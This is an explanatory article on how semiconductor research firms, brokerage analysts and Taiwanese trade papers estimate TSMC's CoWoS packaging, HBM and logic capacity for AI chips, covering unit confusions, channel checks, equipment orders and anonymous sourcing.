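# How semiconductor market-research firms and the Taiwanese trade press estimate chipmaking capacity

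## What the capacity figures measure and who publishes them

Chipmaking capacity is the amount of silicon a factory, or fab, can process in a given time, usually measured in wafers per month (wpm). A wafer is the disc on which a fab builds chips, and in advanced plants it is 300 mm across. In recent years, investors and governments have cared most about the capacity to make AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips designed by other firms, makes most of the leading ones.

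No chipmaker publishes a full account of how many AI chips it can make. The available figures come from market-research firms, the specialist company SemiAnalysis, analysts at banks and brokerages, and the trade press, much of it Taiwanese. They write mainly for investors and for companies that buy or sell chips. Governments could also use the figures if states agreed to limit or monitor AI development, since inspectors would have to check what chipmakers declared about their own plants.

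### How an AI chip comes together

Nvidia's H100, a processor in high demand in 2023, has at its centre a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, with an area of 814 square millimetres. Around it are six positions for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory dies stacked vertically, usually eight on top of a controller die. The common version of the H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and a blank piece of silicon in the sixth position keeps the package rigid. All seven pieces rest on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries signals between them, and the interposer rests on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. TSMC calls this way of joining dies "chip on wafer on substrate", or CoWoS. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) point out in *AI Capacity Constraints* that HBM has too many connections for an ordinary circuit board to carry,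 so almost every chip with HBM needs this kind of packaging.

The three jobs happen in different plants and at different times. TSMC made the H100's logic dies at Fab 18 in Tainan, and it does the packaging in separate buildings with separate machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The research group Epoch AI dates the logic die to roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and the packaging to roughly eight weeks before, with the memory bought before that.

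Each step therefore has its own capacity, and spare capacity in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. Suppose TSMC could process enough logic wafers for a million H100s in a quarter and package them all, but the memory makers could supply only three million working stacks. Each H100 uses five stacks, so Nvidia would get 600,000 chips.

The production step that limits AI chip supply has changed. In 2023, according to Patel and colleagues, TSMC was using less than 70% of the production lines most similar to the H100's because demand for phones and PCs had slumped, while CoWoS and HBM could not keep up. Epoch AI found much the same for 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and, by value, of its HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. By September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026, DigiTimes) described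 TSMC's two newest generations of logic production as in short supply too. A CoWoS figure was therefore a reasonable stand-in for AI chip supply in 2023 or 2025 but is a weaker one now.

### What TSMC discloses

TSMC is fairly open about its total wafer figures. It puts the 2025 capacity of all its fabs at more than 17 million "12-inch equivalent" wafers (12-inch is the trade's name for 300 mm). Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists 15.022 million wafers shipped that year and breaks down wafer revenue by technology generation.

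Epoch AI notes that TSMC does not publicly disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch took its CoWoS levels from TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, and SemiWiki, an industry website. TSMC's executives give only qualitative descriptions and growth rates. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that the chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" on the July 2026 earnings call. Two months earlier, the company had forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow at a compound annual rate of more than 80% from 2022 to 2027.

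At a growth rate of at least 80% a year, capacity in 2027 should be at least about 19 times that of 2022 (1.8 to the fifth power), but the number of wafers depends on the starting point. A 2022 level of 10,000 wafers per month gives about 190,000 in 2027, and 15,000 gives about 280,000. Every public figure for CoWoS capacity in wafers per month is an outside estimate, including the many printed without qualification.

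### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Capacity is the amount a production line could process, as distinct from its output, the amount it did process. Dividing TSMC's 2025 shipments by its capacity gives a rough utilisation rate of at most 88%. Design & Reuse's commentary *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) applied the same division to TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC and got more than 100% in some quarters, which it attributed to differences in definition and timing. Wafer banks are one source of timing differences. Patel and colleagues describe how TSMC will hold a customer's nearly finished wafers on its own books until packaging capacity is available, so a wafer can go through the fab in one quarter and be counted in shipments much later.

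The press uses "output" and "capacity" interchangeably. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), a DigiTimes story from July 2026, refers to monthly "output". The Chinese version, which reached mainland readers through Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), gives a target for monthly capacity. A capacity target is what a line is planned to be able to make, which may differ from both the capacity it reaches and the number of wafers it produces.

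Floor space is an even less direct measure. When TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan in 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that its cleanroom had room for up to a million wafers a year of capacity. They added that TSMC had not yet installed nearly enough machines to reach that figure, and that the space would also be used for packaging methods other than CoWoS.

Then there is the exit rate, meaning the monthly capacity a line has reached by the end of a year. Most CoWoS forecasts are exit rates, often without the label. Suppose capacity rises evenly from 70,000 wpm at the start of a year to 130,000 at the end, which is close to what DigiTimes reported for TSMC from 2025 to the end of 2026. The average over the year is 100,000 wpm, so twelve months of full running produce

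(70,000 + 130,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1.2 million wafers.

Multiplying the exit rate by twelve gives 1.56 million, which is 30% too high if capacity rose evenly over the year. If the new machines all started running in October instead, the line would run at 70,000 a month for nine months and 130,000 a month for three, so the same two published numbers would give a yearly total of 1.02 million.

Epoch AI made this conversion for 2025. It interpolated linearly between year-end levels of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025, then shifted the window eight weeks earlier to match the chips that shipped in 2025. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Multiplying the midpoint of the 2025 year-end range by twelve would have given 840,000.

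Capacity figures also differ in whose capacity they cover. TSMC passes some packaging work to outside firms, known as OSATs (outsourced assembly and test companies). TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), a news item from June, relays an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wpm for TSMC alone in 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from the outside packagers, for an industry total that "could approach 200,000". The ranges add up to between 170,000 and 200,000, so 200,000 is the upper limit. The DigiTimes story, published less than a month later, also gives 200,000, but for TSMC alone in 2027. Recording both as "CoWoS, 200,000 wpm" would make them appear to agree, although they cover different sets of companies in different years.

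HBM figures are even harder to compare, because people count HBM in wafers, stacks, bits and dollars. A million of the eight-layer, 16-gigabyte stacks in the H100 hold 16 million gigabytes and use eight million memory dies. A million of the twelve-layer, 24-gigabyte stacks that followed hold 24 million gigabytes and use twelve million dies. The number of stacks is the same, but the bits, and the wafers needed to make them, are up by half. Dollar figures, which Epoch AI uses to estimate HBM supply, also depend on price. Epoch AI starts from Micron's public estimates of a market worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. That near-doubling could reflect more memory, higher prices or both, so converting the dollars to gigabytes requires an estimated price.

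Capacity figures also differ in the wafer size they use as a unit. SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment and materials industry, counts in 200 mm equivalents, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one. SEMI (2024) forecast world capacity of just over 30 million wpm for 2024. TSMC's 17 million wafers a year, counted at 300 mm, come to about 1.4 million a month. That is 3.2 million in SEMI's unit, or over 10% of the world total, whereas dividing the unconverted figure by SEMI's total would give less than 5%.

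A CoWoS wafer holds fewer chips as the chips get bigger. Patel and colleagues give 26 by 33 mm as the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 23 interposers of three and a half times that size, about the limit in 2023, and at most 13 of the sixfold size TSMC was then developing. Losses at the wafer's edge reduce both numbers. Packaging capacity measured in wafers can therefore grow by half while the number of chips it can package falls.

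### The statistics chipmakers used to pool

Chipmakers once set definitions like these themselves, through a programme called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), which they ran from 1994 with the backing of trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. A Japanese-language release from SICAS (2009) describes how it worked. Every quarter its 27 members, who took part voluntarily, sent their capacity and their actual wafer starts (the number of wafers entering production) to an outside data collector. The collector sent totals to a central office, which combined them and published worldwide figures. Nobody else, including the members, could see more detailed figures. Members had to state capacity as if their fabs ran around the clock, every day of the year, and leave out work they had contracted to other chipmakers. For the second quarter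 of 2009, SICAS reported 300 mm capacity of 425,800 wafers a week, 91.9% of it in use.

The scheme lost its Taiwanese members in 2011, when TSMC, UMC and the memory maker Nanya withdrew. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) described most comparisons with earlier quarters as invalid from then on. In EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), a TSMC spokeswoman said the company regarded detailed capacity data, by generation and type of technology, as trade secrets. UMC's spokesman said that once TSMC had left, his company would have been the only Taiwanese contract manufacturer in the survey, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". Bill McClean, who ran the research firm IC Insights, estimated that SICAS had covered 88% of world capacity in the 1990s, 70% just before the withdrawals and 57% after them. The American trade association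 stopped publishing the report from the first quarter of 2012.

UMC's objection would apply more strongly to CoWoS. TSMC holds about 70% of the industry's capacity on the June 2026 estimate, so a pooled total would nearly reveal TSMC's own figure. Companies still pool data where no single company has such a large share. Chipmakers share revenue data through WSTS, a member-funded statistics body, and SEMI runs similar programmes for suppliers of equipment and materials. Outsiders have had to estimate capacity for particular technologies.

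### Who produces the figures now

Market-research firms sell reports and data to companies in and around the industry. TrendForce is the firm cited most often for CoWoS and HBM figures. It began in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a service that tracked memory prices, and now has more than 200 staff. TrendForce's *About Us* describes its method only briefly: analysts collect first-hand data from manufacturers and leading suppliers, combine it with secondary sources and build models around production capacity and technology. TrendForce also runs a news desk, separate from its researchers, which published the June 2026 item. The item's figures of 120,000 to 140,000 came from a Taiwanese newspaper, not from TrendForce's own research. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* is a database that tracks over 1,000 fabs individually, with quarterly forecasts of capacity and spending. It covers front-end fabs, which make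 chips on wafers, so it is a better guide to logic and memory wafers than to packaging. TechInsights, a Canadian firm best known for taking finished chips apart, and Counterpoint Research also sell market estimates.

SemiAnalysis, which Dylan Patel runs, started as a newsletter and sells its detailed work by subscription. The 2023 article by Patel and colleagues is typical. Its free part explains how an H100 is put together and includes a chart of who uses CoWoS capacity, with a warning that it is not to scale. The real units are for paying readers, as are estimates for named customers from Nvidia down to ZTE. Patel and colleagues refer to their "channel checks", the practice of asking suppliers and customers what they see.

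Broker (or sell-side) analysts work at banks and brokerages and write research for investors. They have regular access to TSMC's management. The transcript of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call (TSMC, 2025) lists analysts from Morgan Stanley, UBS, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Cowen and Macquarie, and the July 2026 transcript (TSMC, 2026) lists analysts from Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and the Taiwanese broker KGI. Their reports go to clients, so the public mostly sees the numbers second-hand. In August 2026, for example, the DigiTimes reporter Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported a Morgan Stanley forecast of each customer's share of TSMC's packaging in 2027, which TSMC's published figures do not include either.

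The trade papers are mostly in Taipei. DigiTimes covers the electronics supply chain in Chinese and English and keeps most of its articles behind a paywall. Economic Daily News and Commercial Times are Chinese-language business dailies, and MoneyDJ is a financial news site. Their reporters make some estimates themselves, but more often they print what others tell them, and they seldom name the source. Chen's 200,000 was based on "market chatter". The June estimate came from Economic Daily News, which credited "institutional investors", the Taiwanese papers' usual label for unnamed analysts and fund managers. Some of those analysts may well work at the brokerages on TSMC's call list.

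## How research firms and brokers question the supply chain

In a supply-chain check, or channel check, an analyst asks a chipmaker's suppliers and customers about their dealings with it, then uses the answers to estimate how much the chipmaker can produce now or plans to produce later.

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues gave an early example from the AI boom. Micron's chief business officer had told investors that the company's next generation of HBM would reach volume production in early 2024 and win a bigger market share than Micron had in ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues found this hard to believe. In all their channel checks, SK Hynix was strongest in new generations of HBM, and Samsung was trying to catch up by adding supply and making deals. They did not name the people they had asked or say how many there were, and most published checks omit the same details. Bajarin (2026),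 in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, likewise cites unnamed "supply chain checks" as evidence that Nvidia was securing most of the CoWoS capacity TSMC kept adding to its plans.

### Who can see what

Equipment makers are obvious companies to ask about future capacity, since a packaging line short of machines cannot grow until more arrive. CoWoS needs many kinds of machine, and Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) describe the steps in *AI Expansion*. TSMC first makes the interposer by etching holes into blank silicon, filling them with copper and laying wiring on top. Bonding machines place the processor and memory dies on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that holds them there. The line then fills the gaps with resin, moulds more resin around the dies, grinds the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, cuts up the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate.

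A company that makes bonding machines knows how many TSMC has ordered from it and when they are due. But those orders cover only one step of the process, and the company does not see its rivals' orders and may not know what TSMC does with a machine after installing it. Patel and colleagues looked at 28 firms that supply CoWoS and HBM production, and found that some were not getting relatively large orders although their machines were used in the process. Their earlier article suggests one reason. TSMC had spare capacity in fan-out packaging, a method used mainly for smartphone processors, and could convert some of it to CoWoS steps such as plating, grinding and moulding. A lack of new orders at a plating-machine maker in 2023 was therefore poor evidence that CoWoS capacity was not growing. Analysts needed to question the makers of the machines TSMC was short of.

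Suppliers of substrates, resins and chemicals know how much material a plant buys. Purchases track output more closely than capacity, because an idle machine uses no resin. The figures can still mislead if the plant is stockpiling, or if the supplier cannot tell how much of a material goes into each product.

Outside packagers know what work other companies have sent them. Nvidia turned to them when TSMC's lines filled up, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024). Amkor began providing capacity in the last quarter of 2023, and SPIL, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese packager ASE, was due to follow in the first quarter of 2024. Patel and colleagues note that packagers like these have to get their silicon interposers from a foundry such as UMC. If a packager claims a large expansion, an analyst can therefore check whether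 its interposer supplier is expanding too.

Chip buyers know their own allocation but seldom anyone else's. Bajarin puts Nvidia's 2026 allocation at about 650,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly half of the year's production, and expects TSMC's capacity to reach 140,000 wafers per month by the end of the year. Bajarin describes the 140,000 as TSMC's guidance, although TSMC publishes no such figure. If capacity rises evenly from about 70,000 to 140,000 wafers per month, it averages 105,000 and the year's total is 1.26 million wafers. Nvidia's 650,000 would be 52% of that, which agrees with Bajarin's estimate of half. But that estimate probably comes from the same capacity forecast, so the agreement adds little support for the 140,000.

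Buyers' answers are least reliable in a shortage, which is when analysts most want them. Earlier theoretical work showed that customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Krishnan, Kleindorfer and Heching (*Demand Distortions and Capacity Allocation Policies*, 2007) looked for distortions of this kind in a large chipmaker's records, using 300,000 observations of forecasts and orders from 2,565 customers. They found that rationing made customers' forecasts more erratic, led customers to bunch their orders and drove some away. The disturbance also spread from one customer's forecasts to other customers' forecasts. The data cover ordinary chip orders between 1999 and 2004, but TSMC has been rationing CoWoS for years, and its customers have the same reasons to overstate their needs.

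### From answers to a wafer figure

Market-research firms give only an outline of how they combine such answers. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Market Research Methodology* is the more detailed of the two best-known accounts. The firm triangulates, approaching a question from "at least three different directions" where possible. It sends questionnaires to suppliers and users, estimates supply from one set of data and demand from buyers' data, and compares both with annual reports and press coverage. It fills gaps with its own models, then confirms the result through a "data-beta site", a term it does not explain.

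An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for a packaging line. Suppose the equipment makers' answers add up to 30 bonding machines, and bonding is the slowest step on the line, so that it sets the limit for all the others. Each machine handles 6 wafers an hour and is available 85% of the time, and a month has 720 hours. The line's capacity is then

30 × 6 × 0.85 × 720 ≈ 110,000 wafers per month.

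The analyst also asks the substrate makers, who between them ship 1.4 million substrates a month for this kind of package. With 16 packages on a wafer, that corresponds to 87,500 wafers a month. The chip buyers report allocations that total 1.02 million wafers for the year, or 85,000 a month. Both figures are well below 110,000, so the analyst goes back to the equipment makers and learns that a fifth of the bonding machines went to a line for another type of packaging. That leaves 24 machines:

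24 × 6 × 0.85 × 720 ≈ 88,000 wafers per month.

The three routes now agree, and the analyst publishes a figure of 88,000 wpm, or perhaps a range of 85,000 to 90,000. If nobody had asked about the six missing machines, the published figure might have been 110,000.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the substrate makers and chip buyers were describing output, while the equipment makers were describing capacity. If all 30 machines had been packaging CoWoS wafers but standing idle a fifth of the time because memory was short, the substrate and allocation figures would have been the same, but the true capacity would have been 110,000. The difference may not matter to an investor who wants to know how many chips Nvidia can sell this quarter, but it would mislead anyone estimating how many chips the line could make once the memory arrives.

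The other inputs matter about as much as the number of machines. If the machines are available 75% of the time instead of 85%, 30 of them can process about 97,000 wafers a month. The speed of 6 wafers an hour also depends on the chip. Suppose a bonding machine places 960 dies an hour. A wafer with 16 packages of ten dies each (two processor dies and eight memory stacks) needs 160 placements, so the machine processes 6 wafers an hour. If the next generation of chip has 16 dies in a package and only 12 packages fit on a wafer, each wafer needs 192 placements and the speed falls to 5 wafers an hour. The 30 machines can then process about 92,000 wafers a month. Two analysts who agree on the number of machines could therefore publish figures a fifth apart, and readers would not know why because analysts seldom publish their inputs.

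TrendForce describes its method more briefly, and its price list gives a better idea of what it thinks it can estimate. It sells subscribers the capacity utilisation of each fab at the large foundries and the number of wafers that major clients put into production at advanced nodes. For HBM, it sells wafer capacity, output by number of layers and revenue by supplier, which it updates every January, April, July and October. It also publishes bulletins on individual foundries every two weeks. Publishing this often means going back to the same informants repeatedly, which should help the firm learn whose answers tend to be accurate.

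A research firm can also compare some of its estimates with published results. TechInsights says it adds an analysis of errors to its forecasts as new data come in. Analysts can check their estimates of total wafers every quarter against the shipments TSMC reports. They have no such figure for CoWoS, so an analyst who overestimates the speed of a bonding machine may keep doing so for years.

### What equipment orders reveal, and when

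Orders for machines are the closest thing to advance notice of new capacity. In July 2026 Chen reported that lead times for packaging equipment were at least seven to nine months. A machine that TSMC ordered at the start of August would therefore arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would still have to install and test it before it added capacity. An analyst who learned of the order immediately would know about the expansion roughly three quarters before the machine arrived.

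A TrendForce news item from March 2024, which relayed a report by MoneyDJ, gives an example of estimating capacity from equipment orders. TSMC had resumed ordering CoWoS equipment in April 2023, added more in June and October, and placed scattered orders after that. In March 2024 it placed a new wave of orders with Taiwanese equipment makers for delivery in the fourth quarter, seven to nine months later. On that basis MoneyDJ's sources raised their estimate for the end of 2024 from between 32,000 and 35,000 wpm to over 40,000. The item does not give the number or type of machines, so readers could not redo the calculation. Epoch AI later put the year-end level at 35,000 to 40,000, citing TrendForce and SemiWiki. The sources were therefore right to raise their estimate, but "over 40,000" was probably a little high.

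Part of the difficulty is that equipment makers hear about machine orders long before chipmakers commit to them. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The chipmaker gave its suppliers forecasts reaching 24 months or more ahead as "soft orders", which did not bind it to buy. It usually placed the firm order only three to six months before delivery. The machines took longer than that to build, so suppliers had to start work based on a forecast.

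Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm ones, and the chipmaker cancelled the rest. It also moved the delivery date of an average order by a total of 3.76 months, counting changes both earlier and later. Suppliers responded to frequent cancellations by delivering more slowly, especially when demand for equipment was strong. The chipmaker cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. An equipment maker that tells an analyst it expects to deliver 100 machines next year may be reporting its soft orders accurately, but at the rate in this study only about 53 of them would end up in a fab.

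That rate comes from a single buyer about 25 years ago, over a period that included both a boom and a slump, so it would be a mistake to apply it to TSMC today. TSMC has been short of packaging capacity for years, which gives it less reason to cancel. But the rate was that low even though the buyer had a single supplier for each type of machine, and so was not placing the same order with two rivals. Where a buyer does place double orders, or where its own customers have done so and inflated its view of demand, a larger share of orders will never become purchases.

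Delays in dividing up the orders cause a different error. Chen reported that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide the orders among them and feared a price war. At that stage, rival suppliers may count the same machines. If TSMC plans to buy 30 machines and two suppliers each expect to sell it 20, an analyst who adds up their answers gets 40. An analyst who counts only confirmed orders gets too low a number, possibly zero. The same story included market talk of at least 200,000 wpm in 2027, which must have rested at least partly on plans that TSMC had not yet turned into orders.

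Even a confirmed order may not show which packaging line a machine is for. Plating, grinding and moulding machines, for example, can serve fan-out packaging as well as CoWoS. TSMC was also expanding SoIC, its method of stacking dies directly on top of one another. According to the March 2024 item, SoIC capacity was around 2,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, with a target of nearly 6,000 a year later. An equipment maker that sells to several of these lines may know only which plant will receive the machine. Some capacity also comes from upgraded older machines, which a count of newly built machines would leave out. In the sample of Terwiesch and colleagues, about 8.5% of the tools were older models upgraded for the latest process.

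### Whether better access makes for better forecasts

Accounting researchers have tested whether analysts who visit plants, or who cover both a supplier and its customer, forecast company earnings better than other analysts. Their studies do not cover estimates of production capacity.

The clearest result on plant visits comes from China, where the Shenzhen Stock Exchange has made listed companies disclose who visits them. In *Seeing is believing*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2016) collected 6,651 visits to 931 companies between 2009 and 2012. Analysts and company staff described a typical visit as a briefing and questions followed by a tour of the site. For each visit, Cheng and colleagues compared the analysts who went with those who followed the same company but did not go, measuring how much each group's forecasts improved from the six months before the visit to the month after it.

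Analysts who visited a company and those who did not were about equally accurate beforehand, with errors averaging around 1.24% of the share price. Afterwards the visitors' average error was 1.08% and the others' 1.20%. After allowing for other differences, Cheng and colleagues estimate that visiting reduced the original error by about 10%. The gain was larger at manufacturers, at companies with a high share of physical assets and when analysts went without their clients. Because the two groups started out about equally accurate, the gain probably doesn't just reflect better analysts making more visits. Cheng and colleagues accept, however, that some of it may come from the research analysts do to prepare for a visit.

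The stronger result for manufacturers suggests that the gain comes from seeing the plant and machinery. If so, a visit might help with estimating capacity at least as much as with forecasting earnings. But most of a supply-chain check takes place away from the plant. A study by Eugene Soltes, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, is closer to that situation. It covered 75 private exchanges, mostly phone calls, between analysts and the top executives of one large American company, and found no improvement in the analysts' forecasts afterwards. One company is too little evidence for a general conclusion, and Soltes's analysts were talking to the company they covered, whereas in a supply-chain check they talk to its suppliers and customers.

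*Analyst following along the supply chain* (Guan, Wong and Zhang, 2015) found that analysts who followed both a supplier and its customer forecast the supplier's earnings more accurately than analysts who followed only the supplier. Both groups revised their forecasts for the supplier when the customer announced its earnings, but the forecasts of those who followed both companies improved more. This supports the central assumption of a supply-chain check, that knowing one company's business helps in estimating its trading partner's. *Information complementarities and supply chain analysts* (Luo and Nagarajan, 2015) found the same advantage for supplier companies, but the analysts who specialised in this way made worse forecasts for the other companies they covered. An analyst with good sources among TSMC's suppliers may therefore be less accurate about Samsung, for example.

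Analysts also pass information to the companies they question. *Does common analyst coverage improve suppliers' investment efficiency?* covers 650 Chinese suppliers with listed customers between 2007 and 2018. The same analyst followed both supplier and customer in 37.8% of the pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared coverage was associated with an 8.4% smaller gap between a supplier's investment and the level a statistical model predicted. The study's explanation is that suppliers learn about their customers' prospects from the analysts. *Supply‐Chain Analysts and Supplier Relationship‐Specific Innovation* (Chen, Haw and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that such analysts carry information between suppliers, buyers and investors. A supplier's confidence about TSMC's plans may therefore come partly from analysts.

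Another part may come from the customer. Jochem and Peters (2020), in *Bias Propagation in Economically Linked Firms*, found that when a customer's managers make biased forecasts, its suppliers' forecasts shift the same way. The influence ran only from customer to supplier, and only when the customer had issued its forecast first. It was stronger when suppliers had less confidence in their own views. This weakens the case for triangulation, because TechInsights' three directions are most useful when the answers are independent. An analyst who asks three of TSMC's equipment makers about demand for 2027 may be hearing TSMC's own outlook from each of them.

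## How Taiwanese trade papers use unnamed sources

Reporters at the Taiwanese trade papers interview many of the same equipment makers, packagers and analysts as the research firms do, but they print individual figures as news. Most of their sources are anonymous, so readers have to judge a figure by a stock phrase such as "supply chain sources".

### How a figure reaches print

Many CoWoS capacity figures start with the early estimates TSMC gives equipment makers of the machines it will need in a coming year. btarunr's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (October 2024) relayed a MoneyDJ report that TSMC had given equipment makers its requirements for 2026. Early in 2026 TSMC gave suppliers an estimate for 2027, according to DigiTimes's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), the Chinese original of the July story about 200,000 wafers per month. A reporter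 who hears about such an estimate can print a capacity figure long before TSMC has bought the machines.

The English version carries the byline of Monica Chen, who reports from Taipei and from Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. Some DigiTimes stories add a second byline from the company's English-language side, such as *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* (Chen and Chen). The English text came out at 12:59 on 10 July, three quarters of an hour after a mainland Chinese newswire's summary of the Chinese story appeared on Eastmoney.

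Other figures come from brokerages. A newspaper obtains an analyst's report to clients or talks to the analyst, then attributes the number to "institutional investors".

### Reading the attributions

"Institutional investors" (法人, literally "legal persons") at least places the source in finance. Such people mostly work from models, and their figures are often yearly totals. TrendForce, for example, relays an institutional projection that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will be about 1.3 million units in 2026, presumably wafers, and could reach 2 million in 2027. A line that grew evenly from 130,000 wpm at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later could process

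(130,000 + 200,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1.98 million wafers

in 2027. The investors' 2 million therefore fits the target that DigiTimes reported from equipment makers. They may have reached it independently or simply started from the same target, and the label gives readers no way to find out.

"Supply chain sources" could be anyone from a chemicals supplier to a chip designer, though readers can sometimes infer the likely type of source from the claim. In September 2026 Chen credited supply chain sources with the news that Amazon's cloud business had sent more AI chip designs to TSMC and that its chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometre capacity. A maker of bonding machines would be unlikely to know that. In June, Chen (2026), in *Global suppliers race accelerates*, used the phrase for a report that the first demonstration machines for a new packaging method were in place at VisEra, a TSMC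 subsidiary, something toolmakers would know first-hand.

"Equipment suppliers" is a narrower label and so more useful. DigiTimes's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* opens with it, but uses the verb "reveal", which makes a supplier's opinion sound like an established fact. "Industry sources" and "industry estimates" are the vaguest labels that still imply some knowledge, and they can add little. For example, a TrendForce item citing Commercial Times relays industry estimates that TSMC "aims" to raise CoWoS capacity from between 75,000 and 80,000 wpm to as much as 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. The word "aims" presents the figures as TSMC's own target, although they are other people's estimates.

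A paper that attributes a report to "market chatter" does not claim to have a source. The Chinese equivalent is often a single character, 傳 ("rumour has it"), at the start of a headline. Readers cannot learn from any of these labels how many people the reporter spoke to or whether any of them had seen a document.

### The 200,000-wafer story, line by line

The Chinese headline of the July story opens with 傳 ("reportedly") and gives CoWoS capacity as "at least" 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. The second half of the headline is about equipment makers waiting anxiously for TSMC to finish dividing up its orders.

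Supply chain firms told DigiTimes that nearly all of TSMC's new plants were under construction around the clock. Contractors and suppliers can see this for themselves, and it is good evidence that TSMC was in a hurry. But it gives little support to any particular capacity figure, since a finished building may stand half empty until the machines arrive.

The next item in the story is TSMC's estimate of its equipment needs for 2027, which had grown sharply. This is probably the best evidence in the story, because the suppliers received the estimate directly. But it is a forecast, much like the "soft orders" studied by Terwiesch and colleagues, nearly half of which the chipmaker cancelled.

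Eastmoney reproduces the capacity figures in a short summary. Equipment makers, going by information TSMC had released, put CoWoS capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers per month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026, but the figure "finally" passed 130,000. The target for 2027 was about 200,000. The wording doesn't make clear whether TSMC gave its suppliers these figures or the suppliers worked them out from the machines it asked for. It also makes the 130,000 sound as if it had already been reached, although the end of 2026 was more than five months away.

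The equipment makers then added that 200,000 should be the low end. So TSMC's reported target was "about" 200,000, and the "at least" in the headline reflects the view of companies that hoped to sell it the machines. A higher range, 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, had no source beyond "the market".

The attribution changed in the English versions of the story. In the Chinese text, the 200,000 figure comes from equipment makers citing TSMC, and only the higher range comes from the market. Chen's English version opens by attributing the 200,000 to "market chatter". Nystedt (2026), who posts English digests of Taiwanese news, calls it a rumour from unnamed supply chain sources. English readers could reasonably have thought the figure less reliable than the Chinese reporting suggested.

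The last part concerns the orders TSMC had not yet divided among suppliers and the price war that suppliers feared. Nystedt's summary adds that some suspected TSMC of holding back to force prices down, while others worried about delivering on time. These complaints come from companies in the middle of a negotiation, which stand to gain if TSMC places its orders soon and at good prices. That interest may explain why they were willing to talk, though it does not make their figures false.

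With lead times of at least seven to nine months, a machine arriving in December 2026 would have had to be ordered by about May, so by July the suppliers already knew roughly what would be in place at the end of the year. Most of the machines behind the 2027 figure were still unallocated. The 130,000 for 2026 was therefore much better founded than the 200,000 for 2027, although the story presents them in one series.

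In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), relaying the Taiwanese site TechNews, reported that TSMC planned to reach 260,000 wpm by 2028. If "by 2028" means the start of that year, the reported plan matches the top of the market's July range, but if it means the end, the plan is a year later than the market had hoped in July.

### The newsroom and the research arm

DigiTimes also runs a market-research business, and readers often cannot tell whether a figure "according to DigiTimes" came from the news side or the research side. In *Explaining the Chaiwan model for the mobile device supply chain*, a 2014 interview on the company's site, McManus described the research unit as "run independently" from the news organisation. *About DIGITIMES Asia*, a company profile, describes the news team as covering the day's events and the research arm as taking a longer-term view of the supply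 chain.

Monica Chen's CoWoS stories come from DigiTimes's newsroom. Eric Chen heads the semiconductor team in its research arm and specialises in contract chipmaking and advanced packaging, according to his DigiTimes profile, *Eric Chen*. The two sides draw on similar informants. Jim Hsiao, a senior analyst for PCs and servers, regularly investigates the supply chain to obtain shipment data, according to his DigiTimes profile, *Jim Hsiao*. But the research arm puts the results into tables. A sample report, Eric Chen's (2021) *Global wafer foundry industry analysis and forecast, 2022*, gives monthly capacity for nine chipmakers, marking estimates with an "e" and forecasts with an "f". It also carries a notice that the company does not guarantee its accuracy.

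Readers can check such figures against each other. In June 2025 DigiTimes's research arm forecast that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would grow by 26% to reach 88,000 wpm at the end of 2026, which implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The average for the year would be 79,000 wpm, or 948,000 wafers. The same report put the world's 2026 capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging at 1.313 million wafers, 28% of it "CoWoS-like" work at other companies. That leaves 945,000 for CoWoS proper, nearly the same number.

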